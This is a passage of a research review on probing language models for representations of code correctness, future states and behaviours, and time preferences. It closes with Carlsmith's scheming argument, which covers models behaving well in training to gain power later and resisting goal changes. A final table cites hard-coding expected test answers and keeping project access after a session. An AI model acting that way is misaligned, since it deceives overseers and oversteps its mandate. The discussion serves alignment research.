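The 2025 study computed the direction in only one way. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) used the same four models to compare two ways of computing the direction, two places to read the vector, three prompts for fitting, two prompts for testing, three sources of fitting data and two benchmarks. Across the four models, that makes 576 configurations.

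No configuration was best in every case. On BigCodeBench, averaging the vectors over the whole program gave 71% to 77% accuracy, while reading only the last token gave 48% to 54% with otherwise identical settings. On HumanEval, the last token did better, with 65% to 75% accuracy compared with 50% to 64% for the average.

Replacing PCA with the difference between the mean vectors of correct and wrong programs, as is common in steering, was the only choice that did better on both benchmarks. To see why this can help, suppose that the first coordinate of each vector reflects correctness and the second reflects length, and that four pairs have the differences (1, 5), (1, −5), (1, 4) and (1, −4). The mean difference is (1, 0), which points along correctness. The differences vary only in the second coordinate, so PCA returns the length direction. However, the mean difference also includes anything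 else that differs between the two groups on average, such as the style of reference solutions.

The source of the fitting data mattered most on BigCodeBench. Average accuracy there was 52% when the fitting tasks came from BigCodeBench itself, 35% when they came from a set of beginners' exercises, and 22% when a language model had invented them. On HumanEval, average accuracy fell only from 50% to 43% and 42%.

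Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to remove the incidental differences between right and wrong programs. They made each wrong program by changing one thing in a correct one, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and kept the altered programs that failed their tests. This gave 27,928 programs with an isolated bug for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. A direction fitted on such pairs should depend on the bug and not on style. The table shows its average accuracy in percent.

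| Fitting data | Test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated bugs | New pairs with isolated bugs | 83.3 | 71.6 |
| Isolated bugs | One correct program among four | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Models' failed attempts | One correct program among four | 56.7 | 52.8 |

The direction separated new pairs of the same kind well but did worse than chance when choosing among independent solutions to BigCodeBench tasks. Part of the loss came from the choice of layer, since selecting it on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%. Rewriting the buggy programs in a different style made almost no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt. The low score is also consistent with the worry about authorship, because a program and its damaged copy have the same author. On HumanEval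 the loss was only about five points, so the directions there may depend more on correctness and less on style.

These experiments also keep each program's environment fixed. A correct HumanEval solution passes today and would pass next year on the same version of Python. A direction fitted on such programs could represent "passes now" or "passes whenever someone runs it", and no result so far distinguishes the two. Doing so requires programs that pass at one time and fail at another.

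### Present and later states of a robot in a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a programming language simple enough that every change can be followed. Its programs move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. The language has five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It has no loops or conditions, so each operation produces exactly one new state.

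They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 such programs. Each training text showed five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. The text never showed the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

The experimenters then trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote a program. The probes had to recover three features of the robot's state at that point in the program: the direction it faces, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. They also trained probes to predict the same features one and two operations later, before the model had written those operations.

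A probe can predict a later state well even if the model doesn't represent the future, because the later state is often the same as the present one. Putting down a marker changes none of the three features, and turning doesn't change the robot's position. A fair test compares the probe with the persistence baseline, which predicts that the later state equals the present one. If the robot is two squares north of its start and the next two operations are a turn and a marker, the baseline gets the later position right without using any information about those operations.

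The table gives the accuracy in percent, combined over the three features. The last two probes are small networks with one and two layers.

| Predictor | Present state | One operation later | Two operations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Persistence baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

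The baseline beats every probe at one operation ahead, and only the strongest probe beats it at two, by 1.7 points. Jin and Rinard add that the baseline's accuracy falls much faster than the probes', which suggests that the probes do more than repeat the present state.

The comparison disadvantages the probes, because the baseline starts from the true present state, which the best probe recovers only 82.3% of the time. If that probe predicted that the state it recovered would stay the same, and its mistakes were unrelated to the robot's next operation, it would be right about 0.823 × 0.839 = 69% of the time after one operation and 0.823 × 0.756 = 62% after two, plus a few cases where a mistake happened to match the later state. The two-layer probe reached 79.2% and 77.3%, so it probably uses some information about what comes next.

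The source of that information is less clear. The prompt shows the grid the robot must end up in, and a model near the end of its program could predict the next states from that. The strongest probe may also be computing part of the answer itself, since the linear probe was 15.5 points below the baseline after two operations.

To check how much the probe itself was computing, Jin and Rinard kept the activations and the programs but changed what the operations mean, then recalculated the robot's states and trained new probes to predict them. If the activations held only a list of the operations, a probe should learn the false meanings as easily as the true ones. For states two operations ahead, the two-layer probe scored 77.3% with the true meanings, 75.6% when left and right were swapped, and 65.6% when every operation was given another's meaning. The better fit to the true meanings is good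 evidence that the model represents what its programs do, but it doesn't separate present states from future ones, because each later state depends on the present one.

### Four properties of code under an agent's edits

Coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run tests in a loop, produce longer and more realistic sequences of states. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the activations of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, over 22,714 agent runs. The runs covered 1,231 problems from real software projects, drawn from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. A typical run had 52 steps, each with some reasoning and an action such as opening a file. Only a few of these actions changed the code, with a median of two edits per run and a mean of 3.5.

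After each edit, the experimenters saved the program and determined four properties:

- well-formedness: the program parses or compiles
- full correctness: it passes the benchmark's test suite
- partial correctness: fewer tests fail than at the start of the run
- regression: at least one test that passed at the start now fails

Every vector recorded before the next edit received the same four labels. The experimenters then trained linear probes on five layers of each model and tested them only on problems absent from the training data. They measured success with the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random vector with the property higher than a random vector without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the best layer in each case.

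| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50. The middle layers usually gave the best results. Probes for full and partial correctness still scored 0.63 to 0.78 when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other.

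Well-formedness was hard to detect on SWE-Bench-Verified, where over 92% of the labels are positive. The score was higher on SWE-Bench-Pro, but that benchmark includes several programming languages, and the probe may mostly detect which ones often fail to compile. Laguna's first layer already gave an AUC of 0.76 there, which supports this explanation.

The correctness probes may also have a shortcut. An agent starts with a program that fails the benchmark's tests, so all vectors before the first edit are labelled "fails", and a probe can raise its score a lot by detecting whether the agent has changed anything yet. Suppose that 50 of 100 vectors come before the first edit, and that of the 50 after it, 30 belong to passing code and 20 to failing code. A probe that detects only whether an edit has happened ranks each passing vector above the 50 failing ones from before the edit and level with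 the 20 from after it. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is (50 + 10)/70 = 0.86, higher than any score in the table.

This doesn't show that the probes took the shortcut, but shuffling the labels would not have exposed it if they had. Testing the probes only on vectors recorded after the first edit would expose it, but that test would lose the 38% of runs that had fewer than two edits, because their labels did not change after the first edit.

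### How far ahead the probes can see

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the labels up to 50 steps ahead. They left out the last 50 steps of each run so that they could use the same vectors at every distance. The figures below are approximate AUCs for full correctness in Laguna, at its best layer.

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
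| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The probes stay above chance for at least 25 steps, and are still weakly above it at 50. Silva and colleagues call this distance the agent's latent programming horizon and conclude that agents have an idea of their future programs well before they write them. But they report no persistence baseline in the main text or appendix. Such a baseline matters more here than in the grid because a label can change only when the agent edits the code.

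Consider a run of 100 steps with two edits. The first, at step 20, leaves the tests failing, and the second, at step 70, makes them pass. Only steps 1 to 50 enter the analysis, and the code fails throughout them. The rule "no change" then does as follows:

| Steps ahead | Starting steps for which "no change" is right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 50 | 100% |
| 25 | 1 to 44 | 88% |
| 50 | 1 to 19 | 38% |

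The rule uses no information about the second edit, yet it is right in most cases 25 steps ahead. Its accuracy falls with distance, as the probes' did.

The same reasoning gives an AUC. Suppose a probe detects only whether the code passes now, with an AUC of A₀. Let p be the share of later-passing cases in which the code already passes now, and q the share of later-failing cases in which it passes now. The probe's AUC for the later state is then

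A = 0.5 + (A₀ − 0.5)(p − q).

If the later state is independent of the present one, p equals q and A is 0.5. If the state never changes, p is 1, q is 0, and A equals A₀.

For an example with a realistic amount of change, take 100 vectors, 40 of which belong to passing code. Suppose that 25 steps later, the code passes for 36 of these 40 and for 12 of the other 60. Then p = 36/48 = 0.75 and q = 4/52 = 0.08. With A₀ = 0.77, as on SWE-Bench-Verified, A is 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.67 = 0.68. A probe with no information about the future would thus do better than the measured 0.55. To match the measured results at 25 steps, p − q would have to be only 0.19 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.47 on SWE-Bench-Pro.

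The actual values of p and q depend on how often the labels changed. Silva and colleagues have published their runs, so anyone could calculate both values. If p − q is smaller than these figures, the probes must be using something besides the present state.

A probe could also predict later success by detecting that the problem looks easy, since an agent will probably solve an easy problem whatever its current plan. A problem's difficulty stays the same throughout a run, which would explain why the scores level off after 25 steps instead of falling to 0.5.

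A stricter test would use only vectors recorded while the code fails and measure how well a probe predicts which of them precede a pass 25 steps later. The persistence baseline makes the same prediction for all of them, so its AUC is 0.5. Comparing successful and unsuccessful runs of the same problem would also rule out difficulty as an explanation. The data allow this because the agents attempted each problem up to ten times. If a probe still did better than chance, the vectors would contain information about how that particular run would go. This wouldn't show that the agent uses the information, and Silva and colleagues say that their probes don't show causation.

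### Three claims about code

"Later" has meant two different things in this discussion. In the experiments on robots and agents, the later state results from what the model goes on to write. In "the code will keep working", as the previous section analysed it, a state that holds now continues. Three claims therefore need separating:

1. This code passes now.
2. The code, once edited, will pass later.
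3. This code, left alone, will keep passing as its surroundings change.

Any of them can be true when the one before or after it is false. The table shows three programs. The first relies on an online service that shuts down on Friday, and a programmer will switch the program to another service on Thursday. The second has a bug that a programmer will fix. The third works, but someone is about to break it with a careless edit.

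| Claim | Service shuts down | Bug awaits repair | Careless edit ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| This code passes now | True | False | True |
| The code, once edited, will pass later | True | True | False |
| This code, left alone, will keep passing | False | False | True |

The work on correctness directions by Ribeiro and Devanbu and by Ribeiro and colleagues tests the first claim. Silva and colleagues tested the first claim with probes trained on the present state of an agent's code, and the second with forecasts. Jin and Rinard tested claims similar to the first two, but about the robot's state instead of test results.

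The regression property concerns whether something that worked at the start of a run still works. It tests the first claim, with an added comparison to the past, rather than the third. A regression means that one of the agent's edits broke something, while the libraries and services around the code stayed the same.

None of these probes tests the third claim. An agent's forecast of its own success is closer to "the code will work" than to "the code will keep working". The agent could have accurate information about whether it will get the tests to pass by step 70 but none about whether they will still pass next month.

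### Unchanged code in changing surroundings

The strength of a persistence baseline for the third claim would depend on how often unchanged code keeps passing its tests. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, measured this on eight months of one developer's work with coding agents. He could find a test command for only eight of the 41 software projects written entirely by agents. Five of these eight test suites passed, up to seven weeks after the last change to the project. The other three skipped themselves or could not run in the isolated environment.

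Five passes out of five is encouraging but weak evidence. If each suite had a 45% chance of failing, all five would still pass about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Monperrus also repeated 400 commands that the agents had once run to find something out, such as which options a tool offers. For 109 of them, the outcome showed whether the old answer still held, and it did in 78 cases. The other 31 had changed, for instance because someone had upgraded a tool or a data file had grown. Older answers were not clearly less reliable. The share that still held was 67% for commands less than 30 days old, 78% for those 30 to 90 days old and 68% for older ones. This fits the idea that facts stay true until a particular event ends them, rather than becoming steadily less reliable with time. However, the experiment left out every command that needed the internet, and online services are among the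 things most likely to change.

If most code keeps passing for weeks, testing the third claim requires many cases in which changes elsewhere break code that nobody has edited. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained a language model on such cases. When a coding agent changes one component of a large system, other components that depend on it can fail even though their own code is unchanged. The model learns from the results of actual changes to predict which components will break. The third claim requires this kind of prediction, but Su and colleagues trained the model specifically for it and judged the model by its outputs, so their work doesn't show whether an ordinary language model represents the difference internally. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) gives some behavioural reason for doubt, describing current models as fragile when the versions of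 the packages they rely on change.

The closest probing study is *That's Deprecated!* by Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025). They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python programming problems and recorded which built-in functions the solutions used. They then gave the models each problem again, with a notice that one of these functions no longer existed. A model should infer from this notice that its first solution no longer works, even though the code is unchanged. In most cases, the models still used the function.

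Bae and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the first token of the answer to predict whether the answer would follow the notice or the model's older knowledge. The probes worked well on the kind of task they were trained on. When they were trained on questions about capital cities and Olympic winners and tested on code, accuracy was mostly near 50%. The highest accuracy was 80.65%, in layers 18 to 21 of the largest model, but picking the best of many layers overstates how well such a probe would do on new data.

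These probes test which information the model relies on when it writes new code. A model could keep calling the function out of habit, despite the notice, while still representing that the function is gone. It could also avoid the function without representing what happens to older programs that call it. To test the third claim, the experimenters would have to show the model the notice, then its first solution, and probe for whether that program still runs.

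No published probe appears to test this, although suitable material exists. *BreakGuard* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a new version of a library breaks the programs that use it, by running the same tests with the old and new versions. Its evaluation covers 89 breaking updates across 25 libraries and 31 Java projects. In each case, the same program passes its tests with the old version and fails them with the new one.

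A probing experiment could pair each of these updates with another update of the same library that leaves the program working. The model would read the program, then the release notes for one of the two updates, then the program again. The experimenter would train a probe on the model's activations at the end of the second copy to predict whether the tests pass after the update. Every program passes before the update, so the persistence baseline would be right exactly half the time. The code is the same for both updates, so the probe could not rely on style or on an isolated bug, as the correctness directions might.

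Release notes for breaking updates often contain words such as "removed", which the probe could learn to detect. The experiment should therefore include notes that announce the removal of a function the program never calls. It should also use updates released after the model's training data ends, because the model may have memorized which earlier versions caused problems.

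## Past behaviour, future behaviour and preferred time horizon as internal signals

The probes on coding agents tested for signs of something the agent itself would cause. Other researchers have looked for similar signs of refusals, answers to puzzles and choices about money, and several describe what they found as a model's "horizon", a word that covers three different things.

| Sense | Question | Example with a coding agent |
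|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How far ahead do the activations carry information about what the model will do? | At step 20, a probe can tell whether the tests will pass at step 45 |
| Planning | How far ahead is the outcome that shapes what the model does now? | The agent adds a setting at step 20 because it will need it at step 45 |
| Preference | Which future outcomes does the model favour? | The agent picks a slow repair that lasts a year over a quick one that lasts a week |

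Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish prediction from planning using the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many steps ahead, even though writing the sequence takes no planning. A model's preferred time horizon is separate from both, since a chatbot can recommend a pension that pays out decades later while planning its sentence only a few words ahead.

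### Predicting a behaviour before it appears

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six behaviours could be predicted in four open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. A response either shows each behaviour or doesn't. Three came from multiple-choice questions: taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later, choosing self-preservation, and choosing personal wealth. The other three came from free-form answers: complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction hidden in the input, and siding with a user whom other people had judged to be in the wrong.

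A probe for future behaviour needs a label for every point in the reasoning, and a single run can't supply one, because the same half-finished reasoning can end in different ways. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, give the example of a model that has to name a random number from 1 to 100. It may lean towards low numbers, but a single answer of 86 would hide that. Kortukov and colleagues therefore labelled each sentence by repeated sampling:

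1. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and divided them into sentences.
2. They cut a response off after a given sentence and had the model complete it at least ten times.
3. They labelled that sentence with the share of completions that showed the behaviour.

If the model complied with a harmful request in seven of ten completions, the label was 0.7. Small differences in wording could change how often it complied. In one published example, the model complied 70% of the time after starting with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after "Alright, so I need to". Labels based on ten completions are also noisy, with an average error of 0.12 if the true probability is 0.5.

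The experimenters recorded the residual stream at the end of each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict the label. They used 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing. The probe's estimates were typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice behaviours and by 0.1 to 0.2 on the free-form ones. The probe predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64% to 91% accuracy, exceeding 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

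Some behaviours are so rare or so common that high accuracy means little. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose personal wealth in only 7.7% of its answers, so always predicting that it won't would be right about 92% of the time. The probes clearly beat a baseline that always predicts the average probability, but that baseline is weak when a behaviour is very rare or very common. Suppose the label is 0 for 90% of sentences and 1 for the rest. Always predicting the average, 0.1, gives an average error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while always predicting 0 gives 0.10.

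The probe may also have detected the kind of request, much as a probe on a coding agent could detect an easy problem. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that probes on the prompt alone can predict many of a model's later behaviours. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would rule out this explanation, as it would for the agents.

A model's written reasoning could also help predict its behaviour, since it may describe what the model is going to do. In Ivanova and colleagues' tests, a classifier that only counted words in the reasoning was among the best methods. But activations can contain more information than the text reveals. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, a linear probe on the activations significantly outperformed every text-based method, including human readers, at predicting whether a final response would be safe.

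### Two kinds of signal or two places in the text

Kortukov and colleagues then trained an identical probe using only sentences from the final answers, where the behaviour has already appeared. For all six behaviours, this probe predicted the outcome much worse than the original probe during the reasoning. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answers. They conclude that models represent behaviours that have already happened differently from those that will happen. If they are right, a model has one internal signal for having refused a request and another for being about to refuse.

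However, the two probes also differ in their training data, since only the original was trained on sentences from the reasoning. Text in the middle of the reasoning differs from a final answer in style, content and position, and any of these differences could make a probe fail. The narrowing gap fits both explanations, because late reasoning is closer in time to the final answer and more similar to it as text.

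A model with a single signal for past and future refusals could produce the same result. Suppose the signal averages 6 in final answers that refuse and 2 in those that comply, so the probe learns a threshold of 4. If all values are 4 lower during the reasoning, the signal averages 2 before a refusal and −2 before compliance, and the probe predicts compliance every time. The signal still separates the two cases, but the probe's accuracy is poor because its threshold is too high. The AUC would show this separation because it does not depend on a threshold, but Kortukov and colleagues report only accuracy and average error, which do.

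Other studies confirm that a probe's success can depend on position. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes were used to predict whether a model would later write a certain marker. They worked best just before the reasoning began, where the best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four benchmarks. Later in the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the benchmarks. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a direction for factual statements can even reverse during a conversation, so that a model represents the same information as factual at the start and non-factual at the end. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports that a probe's readings over the whole reasoning distinguish future behaviours better than a single reading does.

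An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the position fixed. A user makes two harmful requests in a row, and the experimenter records the activations at the same point in the model's reasoning about the second. By then, the model has either refused or complied with the first request, and it will go on to refuse or comply with the second. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the experimenter could train one probe to detect the past refusal and another to predict the coming one. If neither probe could classify the behaviour the other was trained on, even with a new threshold, the model would have separate signals for past and future behaviour. Until someone runs such a test, the result shows that the activations contain information about future behaviour, but not that this information has its own format.

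### How far ahead the reasoning is predictable

Whether a model will comply is a yes-or-no question. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations also contain the precise content of later reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same 12 tasks used in the tests. Because the smaller model's reasoning was shorter and more regular, they treated its planning horizon as an upper limit.

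Their method, Tele-Lens, takes the vector h at one token and predicts the token d places later:

p = softmax(GeLU((h + e_d)A)B L).

Here e_d is a learned vector for the distance d, A and B are learned matrices, and GeLU is a standard nonlinear function. L is the model's own output layer, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Versions of the same method predicted the final answer and the length of the reasoning.

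In one task, Parity, the models had to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. They did this by counting through the list in writing. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to the right answer, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | After the third-last digit | After the second-last digit | After the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
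| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The whole list is in the prompt, so a model that could work out the answer internally would have it from the start. But the models' answers were close to random when they had to reply without written reasoning. The probe therefore found no answer because the models had not yet computed one. They may still have planned to count the digits and report the result.

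The probes could predict the next few tokens, but accuracy fell with distance. For the 7B model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. The probes could predict further ahead on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The length of the reasoning was hard to predict except on Parity and one other task, where it depends on the length of the input, which the model can see.

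On easier general-knowledge questions, the first few reasoning tokens already gave some indication of the final answer. Xu and colleagues call this a gist because the early predictions were correct less often than the answers the model gave without reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, probes could predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters interrupted the models and made them answer.

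Linear probes that read one token at a time stayed near chance in this study, while probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded. Xu and colleagues also read one token at a time, so their method may have missed information spread over several tokens. This limitation is unlikely to explain the Parity result, since the models couldn't answer the Parity question directly either.

These results are compatible with those of Kortukov and colleagues. A tendency to refuse can be present early, like the gist of an easy answer, while the result of a long calculation appears only when the model has nearly finished it.

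### Planning a word before writing it

Xu and colleagues write about planning, but they measured prediction. By Hanna and Ameisen's stricter standard, a model plans a later word if its internal representation of that word causes it both to choose earlier words that fit and to write the word itself.

A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". In Qwen3-14B, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When the model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features but often failed the task.

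This is planning by the stricter standard, but only one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, which require planning over a whole line, the Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom adapted the rest of the line to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. Probes were more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the new line, and in Google's Gemma-3 models this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Such probes only measure prediction. But *What's the plan?* (2026) applies a two-part standard like Hanna and Ameisen's and reports evidence of planning over a single line in 23 open models, so it is unclear how common planning is in verse.

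### Short-term and long-term choices in Qwen3-32B

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) measured preferred time horizon in Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, but with its written reasoning switched off. They used 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. One question asked what to consider when developing a roadmap. The short-term answer was what the team could deliver in 30 days, and the long-term answer was what position it wanted in ten years. They computed a direction from the difference between the mean activations for long-term and short-term answers.

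This direction correctly classified 96% of the answers to 100 new questions of the same kind. It correctly classified 77% of the answers to 300 questions without explicit time words, such as whether to contain the damage from a failure or redesign the system.

The experimenters then steered the model along this direction while it chose between two answers. The effect was largest at layer 44. There, on the 100 new questions, the model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time without steering, 93% when steered towards the long term and 34% when steered towards the short term. The difference between the two steered conditions was 59.4 percentage points, compared with 36.5 on the questions without time words. Steering along random directions of the same length changed the share of long-term answers by at most 5.6 points. At the other six layers, the difference between the steered conditions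 was 24 to 38 points with time words and 5 to 15 without.

Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic, while short-term ones are more urgent and practical, so the direction might represent a style of answer instead of a preference about time. To test the direction on a quite different task, Mráz and Shenk asked the model to choose between one sum of money now and another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. The later payment was between 1 and 100 times as large as the immediate one.

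They summarised the choices by the multiple at which the model is indifferent between the two payments. For their range of 1 to 100, the formula simplifies to

m = 100^A,

where A is the share of the range, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model takes the money now. If it takes the money now over half the range, m = 100^0.5 = 10, so it would need $1,000 later to give up $100 now. The table gives the results for layer 40, averaged over all delays.

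| Steering | Indifference multiple | Chose the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

The effect was largest at long delays. For a ten-year wait, the multiple of the money the model required was more than 56 times as high with short-term steering as with long-term steering. The true ratio may be higher, because under short-term steering the model refused to wait even for 100 times the money. The larger effect at long delays suggests that the steering did more than make the word "now" more likely, since that should have had a similar effect at short delays. Steering with random directions produced smaller shifts, often the wrong way. The money task is therefore good evidence that the direction affects preferences about time, though the direction probably affects other things too.

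Much of this evidence comes from strong interventions. In the experiment with paired answers, the vector added at full strength was 36% to 63% as long as the model's usual vectors. The study also did not compare these interventions with telling the model to think long-term, which might have worked just as well.

Mráz and Shenk also tested the steered model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model writes an itinerary for a multi-day trip. Moderate steering towards the long term increased the share of common-sense checks that the itineraries passed, and steering towards the short term lowered it. The strongest long-term steering also lowered it, probably because the text became less coherent. These results are weak evidence of a link between a model's preferred time horizon and its planning ability, because Mráz and Shenk don't know which checks changed, and long-term steering may simply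 have made the model more careful.

### Preferences and deadlines

In a preference about time, the value of an outcome can either decline gradually with delay or drop to nothing after a deadline. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tests both forms, mainly in Qwen3-4B. It uses "time horizon" for the moment at which an agent evaluates outcomes, a narrower meaning than any of the three above.

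For gradual decline, economists often describe human choices with the formula

V = r / (1 + kt),

where r is the reward, t the delay in days and k the discount rate. Human participants had a rate of about 0.013, and the models' rates were below 0.005. By this formula, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a typical person and at least $67 to the models, which are therefore more patient.

The experimenters tested how models handle deadlines by offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In the main test, the money was needed within one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time, so not all language models have this limit.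 However, the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines.

Qwen3-4B represented the time horizons it was given as ordered clusters of activations, from seconds to centuries. But the direction along which the clusters were ordered changed between positions in the prompt, and became stable only where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. At that point, the range of horizons collapsed into two groups, one for short-term choices and one for long-term choices. Information about a deadline can therefore be present in a model's activations without controlling what it chooses.

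Steering also moved this model's preferences in both directions, raising the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. It worked best at layers 19 to 22. Probes were most accurate at layer 26, where steering had much less effect.

In both studies, steering made a model more or less willing to wait. Neither study reports a direction that makes a model disregard everything after a chosen date, which is closer to what a time-limited goal would require.

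## From representing time to having a time-limited goal

No published experiment appears to have isolated a time-limited goal inside a language model. The case for studying a model's concepts of time to learn about the scope of its goals therefore rests on an argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. A goal is built from concepts that the model has. An agent with no concept of a test can't have the goal that tests pass.
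2. A goal limited to the episode needs a concept that separates what happens during the episode from what happens later.
3. Training can't give a model a goal limited to the episode if the model has no such concept.
4. Probes and interventions can show whether the model has the concept.
5. A model's representations of time therefore help to determine whether it can learn a time-limited goal.

### Why a goal might outlast the episode

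The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the scope of goals in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether a model might behave well during training in order to gain power afterwards. To have a reason for doing this, a model would need a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith defines an episode as the calendar time over which an action's consequences can affect the training update. For example, a coding agent might submit its work at noon and have it tested at 12:05. If nothing later changes the update, the episode ends at 12:05, even if people use the code for years.

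One reason to expect beyond-episode goals is that, in Carlsmith's words, "goals don't come with temporal limitations by default", so making a model indifferent to later consequences would take extra work. A model trained on maths problems might simply learn the goal of solving the problem it is given. Even if it only ever gets five minutes per problem, it may care about the solution after the time is up.

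On the other hand, training puts no direct pressure on a model to have such a goal, and penalises the goal whenever it lowers reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it loses the reward for solving it now.

The order in which a model learns things may also matter. Suppose a model learns to collect gold coins before it knows that other episodes exist. "Get coins in this episode" and "get coins over all time" may then lead to the same actions. Developers can distinguish these goals by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalising it for accepting. But a model that wants coins over all time might refuse the trade once it understands how training works, to avoid having its goal changed by training.

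Carlsmith also considers whether training could lengthen a goal's horizon because a longer horizon leads to more reward. A model that understands training and has a long-term goal may try hard to score well, since a low score could lead to changes in the goal. However, training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step would have to raise the reward. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses. The time-horizon direction in Qwen3 suggests that a model's patience can vary by degrees. But a slightly more patient model gains nothing by protecting its goal if developers can still change that goal throughout the period the model cares about.

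### Three goals for one coding agent

Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests at the end of a session. At least three goals would fit this reward: that the tests pass when graded, that the code works, and that the code keeps working. In the table, "the code works" refers only to when the agent submits the program. In ordinary English the phrase has no end date, so an agent with that goal might also care whether the code works next week.

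| Does the goal give a reason to do this? | Tests pass when graded | The code works | The code keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that makes a test fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run the tests before handing in the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard-code the answers that the tests expect | Yes, if easier than a fix | No | No |
| Fix a bug that no test covers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace a function that next month's library release removes | No | No | Yes |
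| Keep access to the project after the session to block careless edits | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows why beyond-episode goals worry people who work on alignment. An agent that wants code to keep working has a reason to retain its influence over the project, even though the goal sounds harmless and many users would welcome the replaced function.

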